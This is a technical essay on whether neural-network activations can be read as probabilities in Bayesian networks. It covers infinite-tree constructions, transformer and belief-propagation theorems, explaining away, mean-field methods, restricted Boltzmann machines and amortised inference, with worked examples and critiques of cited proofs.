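The first theorem concerns any hidden unit H. Let it have observed parents g₁, g₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, …, and hidden parents that are 1 with probabilities σ(p₁), σ(p₂), … and have weights θ₁, θ₂, …. As L grows without limit,

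P(H = 1 | x) → σ(Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ + Σᵢ θᵢσ(pᵢ))

The right-hand side is the forward pass's formula for H. In the directed version of the tree, this follows from the law of large numbers. The average of L independent copies approaches the probability of each copy, so the weighted total approaches a fixed number.

Li and colleagues prove it for a Markov network instead. Summing over the two values of one copy of parent i multiplies the odds of H by

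(1 + exp(pᵢ + θᵢ/L)) / (1 + exp(pᵢ))

There are L such copies, so together they add

L × [log(1 + exp(pᵢ + θᵢ/L)) − log(1 + exp(pᵢ))]

to the log-odds. This is θᵢ times the average slope of the function log(1 + eᵖ) between pᵢ and pᵢ + θᵢ/L. As L grows, the interval shrinks to a point, and the slope at that point is σ(pᵢ). The contribution to the log-odds is therefore θᵢσ(pᵢ), as in the theorem. H also has a child in the tree, and in a Markov network a child can affect its parent's probability, but the weight between them is also divided by L, so its effect disappears. Applying the argument one layer at a time gives the whole forward pass.

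The proof covers sigmoid units. Li and colleagues extend the idea to ReLUs using Nair and Hinton's stack of sigmoids. For other non-negative activation functions, they suggest a Markov network in which an idealised normalisation step rescales activations to between 0 and 1. They note that the normalisation layers used in practice only approximate this step, which adds another source of error.

### Why the gradients match

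The second theorem shows that training with the standard gradient fits the distribution of the infinite tree, not that of the original Bayesian network.

To train a graphical model with hidden variables, we can compare two probabilities for each edge: the probability that both ends are 1 when we know the correct output y, and the same probability when we know only the input. The gradient for one copy of an edge is

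(1/L) × [P(hₙ = 1, hₙ₊₁ = 1 | x, y) − P(hₙ = 1, hₙ₊₁ = 1 | x)]

where hₙ is n steps away from the output. Each difference shrinks as L grows, because every connection between the edge and the output is weak. However, the number of copies of the edge also grows, as Lⁿ⁺¹, and the sum over all of them approaches

(y − ŷ) × [w₀σ′(S₁) × w₁σ′(S₂) × … × wₙ₋₁σ′(Sₙ)] × σ(Sₙ₊₁)

Here ŷ is the network's output, S₁, S₂ and so on are the weighted totals of the units along the path, and σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. Backpropagation, the usual method for computing gradients, gives exactly this product for each path. Adding the products for all the paths through a weight gives its full gradient. So ordinary gradient descent on a sigmoid network with cross-entropy loss also trains the tree by maximum likelihood, adjusting the weights to make the correct outputs more probable.

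Neither proof requires trained weights, so the match is just as exact for an untrained network.

### A side theorem that fails

Li and colleagues switch freely between Bayesian and Markov networks, justifying this with a theorem they describe as common knowledge. They start with a sigmoid Bayesian network whose graph is a tree and build a Markov network on the same graph, giving each edge a factor of eʷ when both ends are 1 and a factor of 1 otherwise. According to the theorem, the two networks have the same joint distribution.

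Two variables are enough to show that they do not. Let A be the parent of B, with weight θ and no biases. In the Bayesian network, A is 1 with probability 1/2. In the Markov network, the combination A = 1, B = 1 has a weight of e^θ and the other three combinations each have a weight of 1, so

P(A = 1) = (1 + e^θ)/(3 + e^θ)

For θ = 1 this is 0.65, and for θ = 8 it is 0.9993. Both networks give the child the same distribution once we know the parent: B is 1 with probability σ(θ) if A is 1, and 1/2 if A is 0. They give the parent different distributions because the edge gives more weight to combinations in which A is 1. In a Bayesian network, adding an unobserved child never changes the probability of its parent.

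The proof normalises the weights incorrectly. It divides each node's weights by a total that depends on the values of the node's parents, as a Bayesian network requires, but a Markov network divides by a single constant, Z. The equivalence holds if we observe all the parents. When a child has several hidden parents, restoring the equivalence requires extra links between those parents. Li and colleagues are also wrong to say that trees don't need these links.

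Fortunately, the error does not affect the two main theorems. Their proofs work directly with a Markov network whose weights are θ/L, and for large L

(1 + e^(θ/L))/(3 + e^(θ/L)) ≈ 1/2 + θ/(8L)

which approaches the Bayesian network's 1/2. The output probabilities also converge. In the Markov version of the w = 8 example, P(y = 1) is 0.995 for L = 1, 0.977 for L = 4 and 0.889 for L = 100. The Bayesian version approaches 0.881 from below and the Markov version approaches it from above. The two trees are different models at every finite size, and they match the same forward pass in the limit.

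### One unit becomes a share of infinitely many variables

In the infinite tree, a hidden unit corresponds to infinitely many binary variables instead of one, and its activation is the share of them that equal 1. If each copy has a probability of 0.3 of being 1, a sample of 100 copies will usually contain between 21 and 39 ones. With infinitely many copies, the share is always exactly 0.3.

So only the individual copies are random. The next layer depends on the share, which is a fixed number for each input. In this respect the tree resembles Buntine's deterministic nodes, though it also explains the gradient.

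The flu example shows how this construction affects meaning. Its Fever variable is a sigmoid unit with a weight of about 4.33 from Infection and a bias of about −2.94, which give the original fever probabilities of 80% with infection and 5% without. For an exposed person, whose chance of infection is 30%, the original network gave a 27.5% chance of fever. The infinite tree gives σ(4.33 × 0.3 − 2.94), or about 16%.

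The reason is that the tree no longer describes a person who either has or hasn't caught flu. Fever now depends on infinitely many copies of the infection, 30% of which are present. Observing a fever used to raise the probability of infection to 87%, but in the tree the probability for any one copy stays at 30%, for the same reason that the last column of the table falls to 0.5. Each copy has so little influence on the outcome that observing the outcome barely changes that copy's probability. The gradient is the sum of these vanishingly small changes over all the copies.

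Infection lost its clear meaning when we made the copies. I think this is the construction's main weakness as an aid to interpretation. It identifies exactly which model the forward pass solves, but if a trained hidden unit represented a yes-or-no fact about the world, the tree would be the wrong model of that fact. Li and colleagues call the tree a substantial approximation to the original Bayesian network. They suggest fine-tuning a trained network with less approximate methods, and experiment with one based on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling algorithm.

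### Coppola's theorems about transformers

Belief propagation is an inference algorithm that repeatedly updates each variable's probability, called a belief, using messages from its neighbours in the graph. On a tree, the final probabilities are exact. If the graph has loops, the same evidence can travel around a loop and be counted twice, so the result is usually approximate.

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets each position in the sequence collect a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Coppola matches attention with the step that gathers the neighbours' beliefs, and the feed-forward network with the step that combines them. For two incoming beliefs m₀ and m₁, the new belief is

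σ(w₀ logit(m₀) + w₁ logit(m₁) + b)

where logit(m) is the log-odds of m. If both weights are 1 and b is 0, this is Bayes' rule for two independent pieces of evidence about the same yes-or-no question, starting from even odds. Two sources that would separately justify beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4 together justify a belief of 0.73.

Coppola proved three main theorems, with versions for the proof checker Lean. The most general one is that for every sigmoid transformer, whatever its weights, there is a factor graph on which each layer performs one round of weighted belief propagation. A factor graph is a way of drawing a Markov network with an extra node for each table of local weights.

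The second theorem states that a transformer with weights Coppola writes out performs one round of exact belief propagation on any factor graph whose tables each link two variables. Every node of the graph becomes a token with eight numbers, including its belief, the four entries of its table and the positions of the nodes it reads. Two attention heads each look up one neighbour. Coppola argues that larger tables can be broken into pairs, though this requires extra layers. Since belief propagation is exact on trees, Coppola concludes that such a transformer, run for enough rounds, gives the correct probability at every node of a tree. However, the Lean code takes as axioms that attention finds the right neighbours, that the feed-forward network computes the Bayesian update and that the conclusion about trees holds, so it does not prove these results.

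The third theorem, on uniqueness, states that a sigmoid transformer that gives exact probabilities for all inputs on such graphs must have w₀ = w₁ = 1 and b = 0 in the combining step, and its attention must look up the right neighbours. The weights and bias are easy to check. If w₀s + w₁t + b has to equal s + t for all log-odds s and t, setting both to 0 gives b = 0, and changing one at a time gives w₀ = w₁ = 1.

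### What "any weights" covers

Coppola says of the general theorem that "the proof is definitional", because the graph is constructed to match the transformer. The graph's edges are the attention weights, and its tables come from the feed-forward weights. This is a legitimate way to prove that such a graph exists, but it also guarantees that every transformer of this kind has a matching graph.

In weighted belief propagation, the combining step matches Bayes' rule only if both its weights are 1, and there is no particular reason for trained weights to be 1. Attention can also depart from ordinary belief propagation by averaging. If two independent sources each justify a belief of 0.9, combining them properly gives about 0.99, but averaging them gives 0.9. So the general theorem does not imply that a trained transformer's numbers are even approximately the probabilities of anything.

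The log-odds are a bigger obstacle. The combining step takes logit(m₀) and logit(m₁) as inputs, but attention delivers the beliefs themselves. Coppola also gives the ordinary formula for a feed-forward network with sigmoid units, σ(W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂), which contains no logit. No choice of weights can supply one exactly, because the inner sigmoids lie between 0 and 1. For fixed weights, the input to the outer sigmoid is therefore bounded, whereas the log-odds of a belief can be arbitrarily large. The theorem therefore applies to a transformer whose feed-forward step has a logit built in.

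The logit makes a large difference in ordinary feed-forward networks. In the w = 8 example, the hidden activation was 0.5 and the forward pass gave σ(8 × 0.5 − 2) ≈ 0.881. Coppola's formula gives σ(8 × logit(0.5) − 2) = σ(−2) ≈ 0.119. If a plain sigmoid network applied a logit before every layer, each logit would cancel the sigmoid before it. Only weighted sums would remain until the final sigmoid, so the network would reduce to a single logistic regression.

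Coppola's graph has one variable for each token position, and the belief for that variable is one of the many numbers stored there. The hidden units inside the feed-forward network have no variables of their own. The graph also generally changes from one input to the next, unlike the graph in the flu example, which was the same for every patient. It changes because attention weights depend on the text, even though the network's weights stay fixed.

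Coppola's dating example shows that a variable's name can easily mislead even when its value is exactly defined. The node "Jack likes Jill" has a belief of 0.8, and "Jill likes Jack" has a belief of 0.4. The combining step gives a belief of 0.73 that they date, but if dating requires both to like each other, the probability can't be above 0.4. The formula treats the two beliefs as independent evidence about dating, when they are beliefs about whether each person likes the other.

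### What the training experiments tested

Coppola trained a transformer with about 5,000 parameters on 18,000 randomly generated factor graphs. Each graph had two yes-or-no variables joined by one table of four weights, and the training targets were the exact probabilities. On 2,000 new graphs, the average error was 0.00075.

The result is accurate, but the task is simple. If f₁₀ is the weight for the first variable being 1 and the second being 0, and so on, then

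P(first variable = 1) = (f₁₀ + f₁₁)/(f₀₀ + f₀₁ + f₁₀ + f₁₁)

and the second probability is a similar fraction. The network learned to compute two fractions from four numbers. It used ReLUs, so the uniqueness theorem does not apply to it, and Coppola acknowledges that its internal activations need not correspond to the quantities in belief propagation.

They can't all come from the combining rule in the paper, because that rule takes only the neighbours' beliefs and doesn't use the table. All beliefs start at 0.5, and combining 0.5 with 0.5 gives 0.5 again, so the beliefs would never change. But the exact probabilities for one of the test graphs were 0.735 and 0.437. Standard belief propagation uses the table to turn each neighbour's belief into a message, and the trained network must also use the table somehow. The same gap undermines the second theorem and the conclusion about trees. The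 exact probabilities depend on the tables, so weights that carry out only this combining rule can't produce those probabilities.

Another 500 trials tested graphs with loops, each with three to six variables. Belief propagation converged every time, and its average error was at most 0.0036 for each type of graph. This is good evidence that it stays accurate despite loops in small graphs with moderate weights. However, these trials ran belief propagation itself, without a transformer.

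Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) provide more relevant evidence. They generated sequences from a tree-shaped model and trained ordinary transformers to recover the value at the root or fill in missing symbols. They report that the trained transformers approximated the exact inference algorithm and learned correlations between nearby symbols before those between more distant ones. The result depended on training, so the experiment could have failed to find it.

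### Random weights and learned meaning

Coppola states that the general theorem holds for trained, random and constructed weights. This generality strengthens the theorem but limits what we can learn from it about what a network has learned. If we choose a sigmoid unit's weights at random, its activation for each input is still the exact probability that some variable equals 1. We can write down the formula for that probability and sample from it, but the variable has no meaning beyond the random choice of weights. Since the same description is true before and after training, it cannot by itself show that the unit has acquired a meaning.

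The description can still be useful. From a particular network's weights, we can work out which inputs make a given variable more likely, and the answers will differ between a trained network and a random one. But that evidence comes from the weights and the data, and the general theorem only provides terms for describing what we find.

The same problem arises in research on causal abstraction, which tries to show that a network implements a simpler algorithm. Researchers replace part of the network's internal state with the state from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. In their experiments, randomly initialised language models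 perfectly matched an algorithm for working out which person in a sentence receives something, even though the models could not do this task.

Sutter and colleagues fix the algorithm and let the translation vary, while Coppola fixes the translation and lets the graph vary. Both approaches leave enough freedom to guarantee a match, so the match is uninformative. Sutter and colleagues did learn something about training, because simpler translations were enough for a perfect match as training went on. A comparable test of the Bayesian-network reading would fix the graph in advance, perhaps from known facts about the data, and check whether a trained network fits it better than a random network does.

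*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of comparison for interpretability in general. (The title alludes to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish.) It proposes applying the same method to a trained network and to copies of it with random weights, and accepting a finding only if it is stronger in the trained network. For probing, which tries to predict some property of the input from a network's activations, this test eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the remaining effects. Other possible comparisons include resetting a single block of the network or using a partly trained version.

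Some methods pass the comparison with random models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in the individual dimensions of language models' activations. On a detection score where 0.5 is chance, three trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84, and versions of them with random weights scored 0.60 to 0.68. In two of the random models, none of the 175 features tested reached the threshold to count as discoverable, and in the third, 11 did. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between the input tokens, which random weights partly preserve.

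Features still need to be compared with a control even when people can understand their names. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few features. A language model described each feature, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random transformers, especially in the larger models. But features in random transformers mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those in trained transformers became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

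## What a hidden unit stands for: a prediction or an inferred cause

In the corresponding Bayesian network, arrows run from the input through the hidden variables to the output. A hidden variable is therefore an intermediate event, and a sigmoid unit's activation in the first layer is the probability of that event given the input. In a generative model, the arrows run from the hidden variables to the data they produce, as an infection produces a fever. A hidden unit's activation should then be the probability of a cause given its observed effects.

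However, two independent causes become dependent once we observe an effect they share, and a forward pass computes only a separate number for each cause, which cannot represent that dependence.

### Which way the arrows run

In Neal's diagnosis example, the layout that runs from symptoms through hidden units to diseases works poorly in reverse, because no hidden unit can represent which symptoms tend to occur together. Neal suggested that people might find the causal layout, from diseases to symptoms, easier to interpret.

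In the layout that runs from symptoms to diseases, two patients with the same symptoms produce the same hidden activations, even if only one of them turns out to have the disease. In the Bayesian network, observing the diagnosis changes the probabilities of the hidden variables. In the earlier example with a weight of 8 and a bias of −2, observing a positive output raises the hidden variable's probability from 0.5 to 0.89, and observing a negative output lowers it to 0.003.

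The weights don't show which way the arrows run. In the flu example, the probability of fever in an exposed person was

P(Fever = 1 | Infection) = σ(4.33 × Infection − 2.94)

Bayes' rule gives the probability of infection in the same form:

P(Infection = 1 | Fever) = σ(4.33 × Fever − 2.41)

The weight is the same in both directions because it is the logarithm of an odds ratio, which is symmetric in the two variables. Only the bias changes, so a unit with a weight of 4.33 could be predicting an effect or inferring a cause.

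The second formula also extends to several symptoms of a single yes-or-no cause. If the symptoms are independent of each other once we know whether the person is infected, each adds its own term to the log-odds, and one sigmoid unit gives the exact posterior probability in one forward pass.

### Explaining away

A second cause changes this. Suppose a warning light comes on if either of two parts fails, and each part fails independently with probability 0.01. The light comes on with probability 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. Given that it is on, the probability that part A has failed is

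0.01 / 0.0199 = 0.5025

and the same holds for part B. The probability that both have failed is 0.0001/0.0199, or about 0.005, and the probability that neither has failed is 0.

If a mechanic finds that part B has failed, the probability that part A has failed drops from 0.5025 back to 0.01, because B already accounts for the light. This effect is called explaining away. Although the failures were independent before the light came on, they are almost mutually exclusive once it is on.

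*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) gives a version with sigmoid units, in which a house jumps and the possible causes are an earthquake and a truck hitting the house. Each cause has a bias of −10, which makes it about 22,000 times more likely to be absent than present. The jump has a bias of −20 and a weight of 20 from each cause, so one cause alone gives it an even chance. Given that the house has jumped, each cause has a probability of almost exactly 0.5, but the probability that both are present is only about 0.00005.

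A sigmoid unit that reads the warning light can easily output 0.5025 for part A, and another can output 0.5025 for part B. Both activations are then exactly right. They go wrong when someone, or a later layer, combines them as if the two failures were independent:

| Failed parts | Exact probability, given the light | Independent units at 0.5025 |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.4975 | 0.2500 |
| Only B | 0.4975 | 0.2500 |
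| Both | 0.0050 | 0.2525 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.2475 |

A mechanic who relied on this combination would expect to replace both parts about fifty times too often and to find nothing wrong a quarter of the time.

Two activations give two numbers, but a distribution over the four combinations of two causes takes three, and the shortfall more than doubles with each added cause. A network can supply some of the missing numbers with extra units, such as one for "both parts have failed", which would have an activation of 0.005. But with hundreds of causes, it can't have a unit for every combination.

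### Sampling the causes

Neal's sigmoid belief networks deal with explaining away by sampling. To infer the causes, the computer fixes the observed variables and repeatedly visits the hidden ones, drawing a new value for each given the current values of all the others. This procedure is Gibbs sampling. The log-odds for hidden unit i are

(total from its parents) + Σⱼ log [P(sⱼ | sᵢ = 1, other parents of j) / P(sⱼ | sᵢ = 0, other parents of j)]

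where the sum runs over the children of unit i and sⱼ is the current value of child j. The first term is what a forward pass through the generative model would use. The sum brings in evidence from the effects, and it depends on whether another cause already accounts for them. Information therefore has to travel both ways along the arrows, and a single pass does not suffice.

Each sample is a complete pattern of causes, so sampling can represent "A or B, but rarely both". But sampling can be slow. Suppose the current sample has part A as the cause of the warning light. The sampler can't switch A off first, because the light would then have no cause. It has to switch B on first, which happens with probability 0.01. Changing from one explanation to the other therefore takes about a hundred sweeps on average, and it is usually hard to tell how many sweeps a large network needs.

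### Variational mean field

Saul and colleagues replaced the sampling with an optimisation. They approximate the posterior distribution of the hidden variables H, given the observed variables V, by a set of independent variables with adjustable averages μᵢ:

Q(H | V) = ∏ᵢ μᵢ^Sᵢ (1 − μᵢ)^(1 − Sᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is the value of hidden variable i, either 0 or 1. Whatever averages we choose,

ln P(V) ≥ Σ_H Q(H | V) ln [P(H, V) / Q(H | V)]

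The two sides differ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to the true posterior. Adjusting the averages to raise the right-hand side therefore brings Q closer to the posterior, and we never need to calculate the posterior.

Applied to the warning light, the method gives averages of (1, 0.01) or (0.01, 1) for parts A and B, rather than 0.5025 for each. The two results are equally good, and the starting values determine which one the calculation reaches. One average must be exactly 1 because, if Q gives any probability to "neither part has failed", which is impossible, the right-hand side contains the logarithm of zero and falls to minus infinity. If part A's average is 1, the best value for part B is 0.01, its probability once we know that A has failed. With either result, the bound on the probability of the light is 0.01, about half the true value of 0.0199.

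So the method finds one coherent explanation and treats it as certain. Haft, Hofmann and Tresp (2002), in *Model-Independent Mean Field Theory as a Local Method for Approximate Propagation*, attribute this to the direction of the divergence, which averages over the simple distribution Q instead of the true posterior. Minimising the divergence in the opposite direction would give the correct 0.5025 for each part, but that amounts to exact inference.

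Their example is a small Bayesian network for children's diseases. A patient has eczema and a mildly sore throat, and the calculation has two solutions:

| | Exact probability | First solution | Second solution | Weighted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles | 0.641 | 0.996 | 0.008 | 0.679 |
| Scarlet fever | 0.301 | 0.008 | 0.985 | 0.322 |
| Red eyes | 0.598 | 0.903 | 0.052 | 0.630 |

The mixture of the two solutions is close to the exact probabilities, although neither solution is close on its own. Haft and colleagues weight each solution by how closely it fits the posterior, here 0.68 for one and 0.32 for the other. The mixture also shows that the patient probably has one disease or the other, which a single list of averages cannot show. In *Approximating Posterior Distributions in Belief Networks using Mixtures*, Bishop, Lawrence and colleagues applied mixtures to sigmoid belief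 networks and found that the results improved systematically as they added components.

More evidence can also remove the problem. When Haft and colleagues added the observation that the patient has red eyes, only the measles solution remained, with a probability of 0.99. If the data almost always point to one explanation, separate activations near 0 and 1 describe the joint distribution well. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) argues that a perceptual system should avoid models that allow several very different interpretations of the same input. This is reasonable for clear photographs, but less so for medical symptoms.

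### How the updates relate to a forward pass

For a sigmoid belief network, Saul and colleagues derive the update

μᵢ = σ(hᵢ + Σⱼ [Jᵢⱼμⱼ + Jⱼᵢ(μⱼ − ξⱼ) + Kⱼᵢ])

where hᵢ is the bias of unit i and Jᵢⱼ is the weight from unit j to unit i. The terms Jᵢⱼμⱼ come from the parents of unit i, and the others come from its children. Kⱼᵢ also depends on the children's other parents. The extra parameter ξⱼ, between 0 and 1, is there because the average of ln(1 + eᶻ) over a random total z has no simple formula. Saul and colleagues replace it with an upper limit and choose ξⱼ to make the limit as tight as possible. In a test case with a bell-curve total, the exact average was 0.806, their limit was 0.818 and the standard limit was 0.974.

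The equation becomes easier to read if each child's total varies little. The two terms for a child then combine into approximately

Jⱼᵢ(μⱼ − σ(z̄ⱼ))

where z̄ⱼ is the child's average total. This is the difference between the child's value and the value its parents predict, multiplied by the connecting weight. If an observed effect is present but the current causes don't predict it, the difference is positive and raises every cause with a positive weight to that effect. As one cause becomes more probable, the prediction improves, the difference shrinks and the support for the other causes falls. This is how explaining away enters the calculation.

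If nobody observes the children, their averages equal their predicted values and the difference is zero. The formula then reduces to σ(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼμⱼ), which is the formula for a forward pass. So variational mean field and the forward pass agree when only the inputs are known and the random variation is small. When the effects are known but the causes are not, the difference matters, and the computer has to repeat the updates until the averages stop changing.

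Saul and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 random networks small enough for exact calculation, with two units in the top layer, four in the middle and six at the bottom. The bound on the log-probability of the data was off by 1.6% on average. The weights in these networks were between −1 and 1, which limits how strong explaining away can be. Saul and colleagues acknowledge that the method must fail where there are logical constraints or strong correlations between uncertain units.

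They also trained one larger network for each handwritten digit and assigned each image to the digit whose network gave it the highest bound. The error rate was 4.6%, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary neural network trained by backpropagation. This shows that the approximation is good enough to learn useful models, but not that the averages were close to the true posterior probabilities, which no one could calculate for networks this large.

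### A separate network for recognition

The Helmholtz machine, which Hinton, Dayan and colleagues introduced in 1995, avoids the repeated updates. It has a generative network that runs from causes to data and a recognition network that runs from data to causes. The two networks share hidden units but not weights. Frey and Hinton (1998) describe two versions in *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*. The stochastic version produces a rough sample of the causes, while the deterministic version calculates a separate probability for each cause in a single upward pass.

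A single forward pass therefore gives an answer, but only an approximate one. Frey and Hinton say the stochastic machine's recognition network is often inaccurate, and that its training method is not guaranteed to improve it. The deterministic version assumes the causes are independent given the data, so it cannot represent explaining away between them.

What a recognition network's activations mean also depends on how the network is trained. Suppose we generate many cases of the warning light from the model and train the network to predict which parts had failed. The best outputs are 0.5025 and 0.5025. If we train it on the variational bound instead, the best outputs are 1 and 0.01, or the reverse. The optimal activation for the same unit, variable and input can therefore be 0.5025 or 1, so we can't interpret it without knowing which loss we used.

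Training on the bound can also change the causes a model learns. Hinton, Osindero and Bao, in *Learning Causally Linked Markov Random Fields*, train a one-layer sigmoid recognition network this way and describe it as a cache for the results of iterative settling. They note that minimising the same objective tends to make the true posterior more independent, so the approximation works well in the trained model. Saul and colleagues show how this can happen even while the model's fit to the data gets worse, because the bound can rise by moving closer to the true log-probability while the log-probability falls. The learned causes are therefore partly the ones that are easy to infer, which need not be the ones that exist in the world.

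In a Helmholtz machine, the generative weights define what each hidden variable causes, and the recognition weights only estimate the variable's value. A network trained to label images has no generative weights, so anyone who interprets its activations as inferred causes has to supply a generative model.

### When one sigmoid layer is exact

For one family of models, a single layer gives the exact posterior over many hidden variables at once. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a Markov network with a layer of visible variables v and a layer of hidden variables h. Links connect the two layers, but no links connect variables within a layer. The probability of a complete pattern is

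P(v, h) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ + Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼvᵢhⱼ)

Once we know v, the exponent is a sum with a separate term for each hidden variable, hⱼ(bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼvᵢ), plus a constant. The hidden variables are therefore independent given the data, and

P(hⱼ = 1 | v) = σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼvᵢ)

We can compute the exact probability of any combination of hidden values by multiplying the activations from a single forward pass. This holds for any weights, trained or random.

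The model achieves this by giving up the independence that causes have in a directed model. Take one visible variable with a bias of −1.35 and two hidden variables, each with a bias of −4 and a weight of 4. If we observe nothing, each hidden variable is 1 with probability 0.26, and learning that one of them is 1 raises the probability for the other to 0.48. If we observe that the visible variable is 1, each hidden variable is 1 with probability 0.5, and learning the value of one doesn't change the probability for the other. The parts behind the warning light showed the opposite pattern, since they were independent before the observation and dependent after it.

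A restricted Boltzmann machine thus can't use one hidden unit for each failed part and still represent the correct posterior, because its hidden units can never be alternatives to each other for a given input. Hinton notes that adding links between hidden units makes exact inference intractable, and he uses ten rounds of mean-field updates per image when he adds them. He also notes that the hidden units stop being independent if some of the visible data are missing.

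The formula for P(hⱼ = 1 | v) is the same as the activation formula for the first hidden layer of any sigmoid network. Every such layer therefore has two exact interpretations. Its activations are the probabilities of intermediate events in an input-to-output Bayesian network, and they are also posterior probabilities in a restricted Boltzmann machine with the same weights. Because the activations are identical, we can't use them to choose between the interpretations. Unlike the Bayesian network, the Boltzmann machine assigns a probability to every input, which we could compare with real data. We have no reason to expect a network trained only on labels to do well in that comparison, because it wasn't trained to model the inputs.

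A hidden unit's weights can be misleading even when its activation is an exact posterior probability, as it is in a restricted Boltzmann machine. Hinton trained one of these machines on images of the digit 2 and found a hidden unit whose weights looked like an edge detector, but he concluded that it was better understood as a local correction. When the other active units produce a 2 whose loop is too tall, turning this unit on removes the top of the loop and draws a line slightly lower down.

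### Stacking the layers

Hinton and colleagues showed in 2006 that a restricted Boltzmann machine is equivalent to a directed sigmoid network with infinitely many layers, in which alternate layers reuse the same weights. Before any data is observed, the layers above a hidden layer make its variables depend on each other in a way that exactly cancels the dependence the data would create. The variables in each layer are then independent in the posterior given the layer below, so an upward pass that samples each layer in turn gives exact samples.

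This led to a method for training deep networks one layer at a time. It trains a restricted Boltzmann machine on the data, fixes its recognition weights, trains the next machine on its hidden values, and repeats this for each further layer. Once the higher layers have different weights, the cancellation is no longer exact. Hinton and colleagues still use the one-pass inference, and they prove that changing the higher layers can still improve a bound on the log-probability of the data. After further fine-tuning, their network with three hidden layers misclassified 1.25% of a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with 1.5% for the best ordinary backpropagation networks not specially designed for the task.

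So the deep network's activations began as exact posterior probabilities in a model with shared weights, but improving that model made them approximate.

### What training asks of outputs and hidden units

Training on labels does give the output units a probabilistic target. Suppose that, among inputs of a certain kind, a proportion p have the label "yes". If the network outputs q for them, the average cross-entropy loss is

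−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of the expected cross-entropy loss is zero only where the network's output q equals the true probability p. For p = 0.7, an output of 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.61, while an output of 0.9 gives 0.76. With enough data and a flexible enough network, successful training therefore pushes the output towards p(y | x), the probability of the label given the input. If the label names a cause, such as a disease, the output is a posterior probability of that cause, even though the network's arrows run from symptoms to disease.

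The loss depends on the hidden activations only through their effect on q, so any activations that produce the same q give the same loss.

Training a sigmoid belief network by maximum likelihood is different, because each hidden variable has a posterior probability given the input and the label. In Neal's learning rule, the weight from unit j to unit i changes in proportion to the posterior average of

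sⱼ(sᵢ − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the parents of unit i give it. For a hidden unit's bias, with the input known and a single hidden layer, this is just the posterior probability minus the activation.

Take the example with an activation of 0.5, an outgoing weight of 8 and an output bias of −2, and suppose the correct label is 0. The posterior probability is 0.003, so Neal's rule gives a change proportional to −0.497. Backpropagation in the ordinary network gives

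(0 − 0.881) × 8 × 0.25 = −1.76

Both lower the activation, but the backpropagation signal measures how quickly the output loss would change if we changed the hidden unit's total. It can't be the distance from the activation to a posterior probability, because a difference between two probabilities can't be less than −1. Even Neal's rule provides no outside standard for the hidden variable, because the posterior it uses comes from the network's own current weights. This doesn't settle whether the data could determine the causes.

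### Networks trained to do inference

In recent work on amortised inference, researchers train networks explicitly to calculate posteriors. They simulate many datasets from a known model, record the hidden quantities that produced each one, and train a network to estimate those quantities from the data. Training takes a lot of computation, but the network can then process each new dataset quickly, without sampling or repeated updates. As in a Helmholtz machine, a single forward pass gives an approximate answer whose quality depends on the training.

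Here the output units are trained to predict the hidden causes of the simulated data, so we know what the outputs stand for, but the network's hidden units have no assigned variables. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, interpret the hidden units as learned basis functions, which the network adds together to form its output. They give the example of networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock), whose internal representations come to resemble sines and cosines. These help with the calculation but are not probabilities of events in the problem. A network can therefore perform Bayesian inference at its outputs without any of its hidden units standing for a random variable in the model.

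This approach can also represent explaining away if the outputs allow it. For the warning light, two separate sigmoid outputs would each learn 0.5025. Four outputs, one for each combination of failed parts, would learn the exact joint distribution. For larger problems, Shreshtth and colleagues describe networks that output the parameters of more flexible distributions, which can have several peaks.

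However, the network learns the posterior of the simulated model, and Shreshtth and colleagues warn that accuracy declines when new data come from a different process than the training data. Suppose that part B starts to fail ten times as often, with probability 0.1. When the light comes on, the correct probabilities are now 0.09 for part A and 0.92 for part B. A network whose only input is the light would still output 0.5025 for both.

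## Whether the data fix the meaning of a hidden variable

Labels do not specify what a network's hidden units should compute, but they could still determine the units indirectly if only one set of units produced the right outputs. This is almost true for a tanh network with one hidden layer if we know the output for every input in some region, but a dataset contains much less information than that. In generative models, very different causes can produce exactly the same data, and we can rule out the alternatives only by making assumptions about the unobserved causes.

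### Changes that leave the function alone

Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, changes only their numbering. Because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), we can also multiply a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights by −1 without changing the totals the next layer receives. A layer of ten tanh units therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings of its weights. In the corresponding Bayesian network, the sign change swaps the codes +1 and −1. If +1 used to mean "infected", −1 now does, which is harmless as long as we know about the swap.

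Sigmoid and tanh units are also interchangeable, because

σ(t) = (1 + tanh(t/2))/2

We can recode a 0/1 variable z as s = 2z − 1, which is −1 or +1, by halving the weights and adjusting the biases. In the earlier example, with weight 8 and bias −2, the output's total changes from 8z − 2 to 4s + 2. Both expressions equal −2 or 6, so the probabilities in the Bayesian network stay the same. The forward pass still gives 0.881, since an average of 0.5 for z corresponds to an average of 0 for s.

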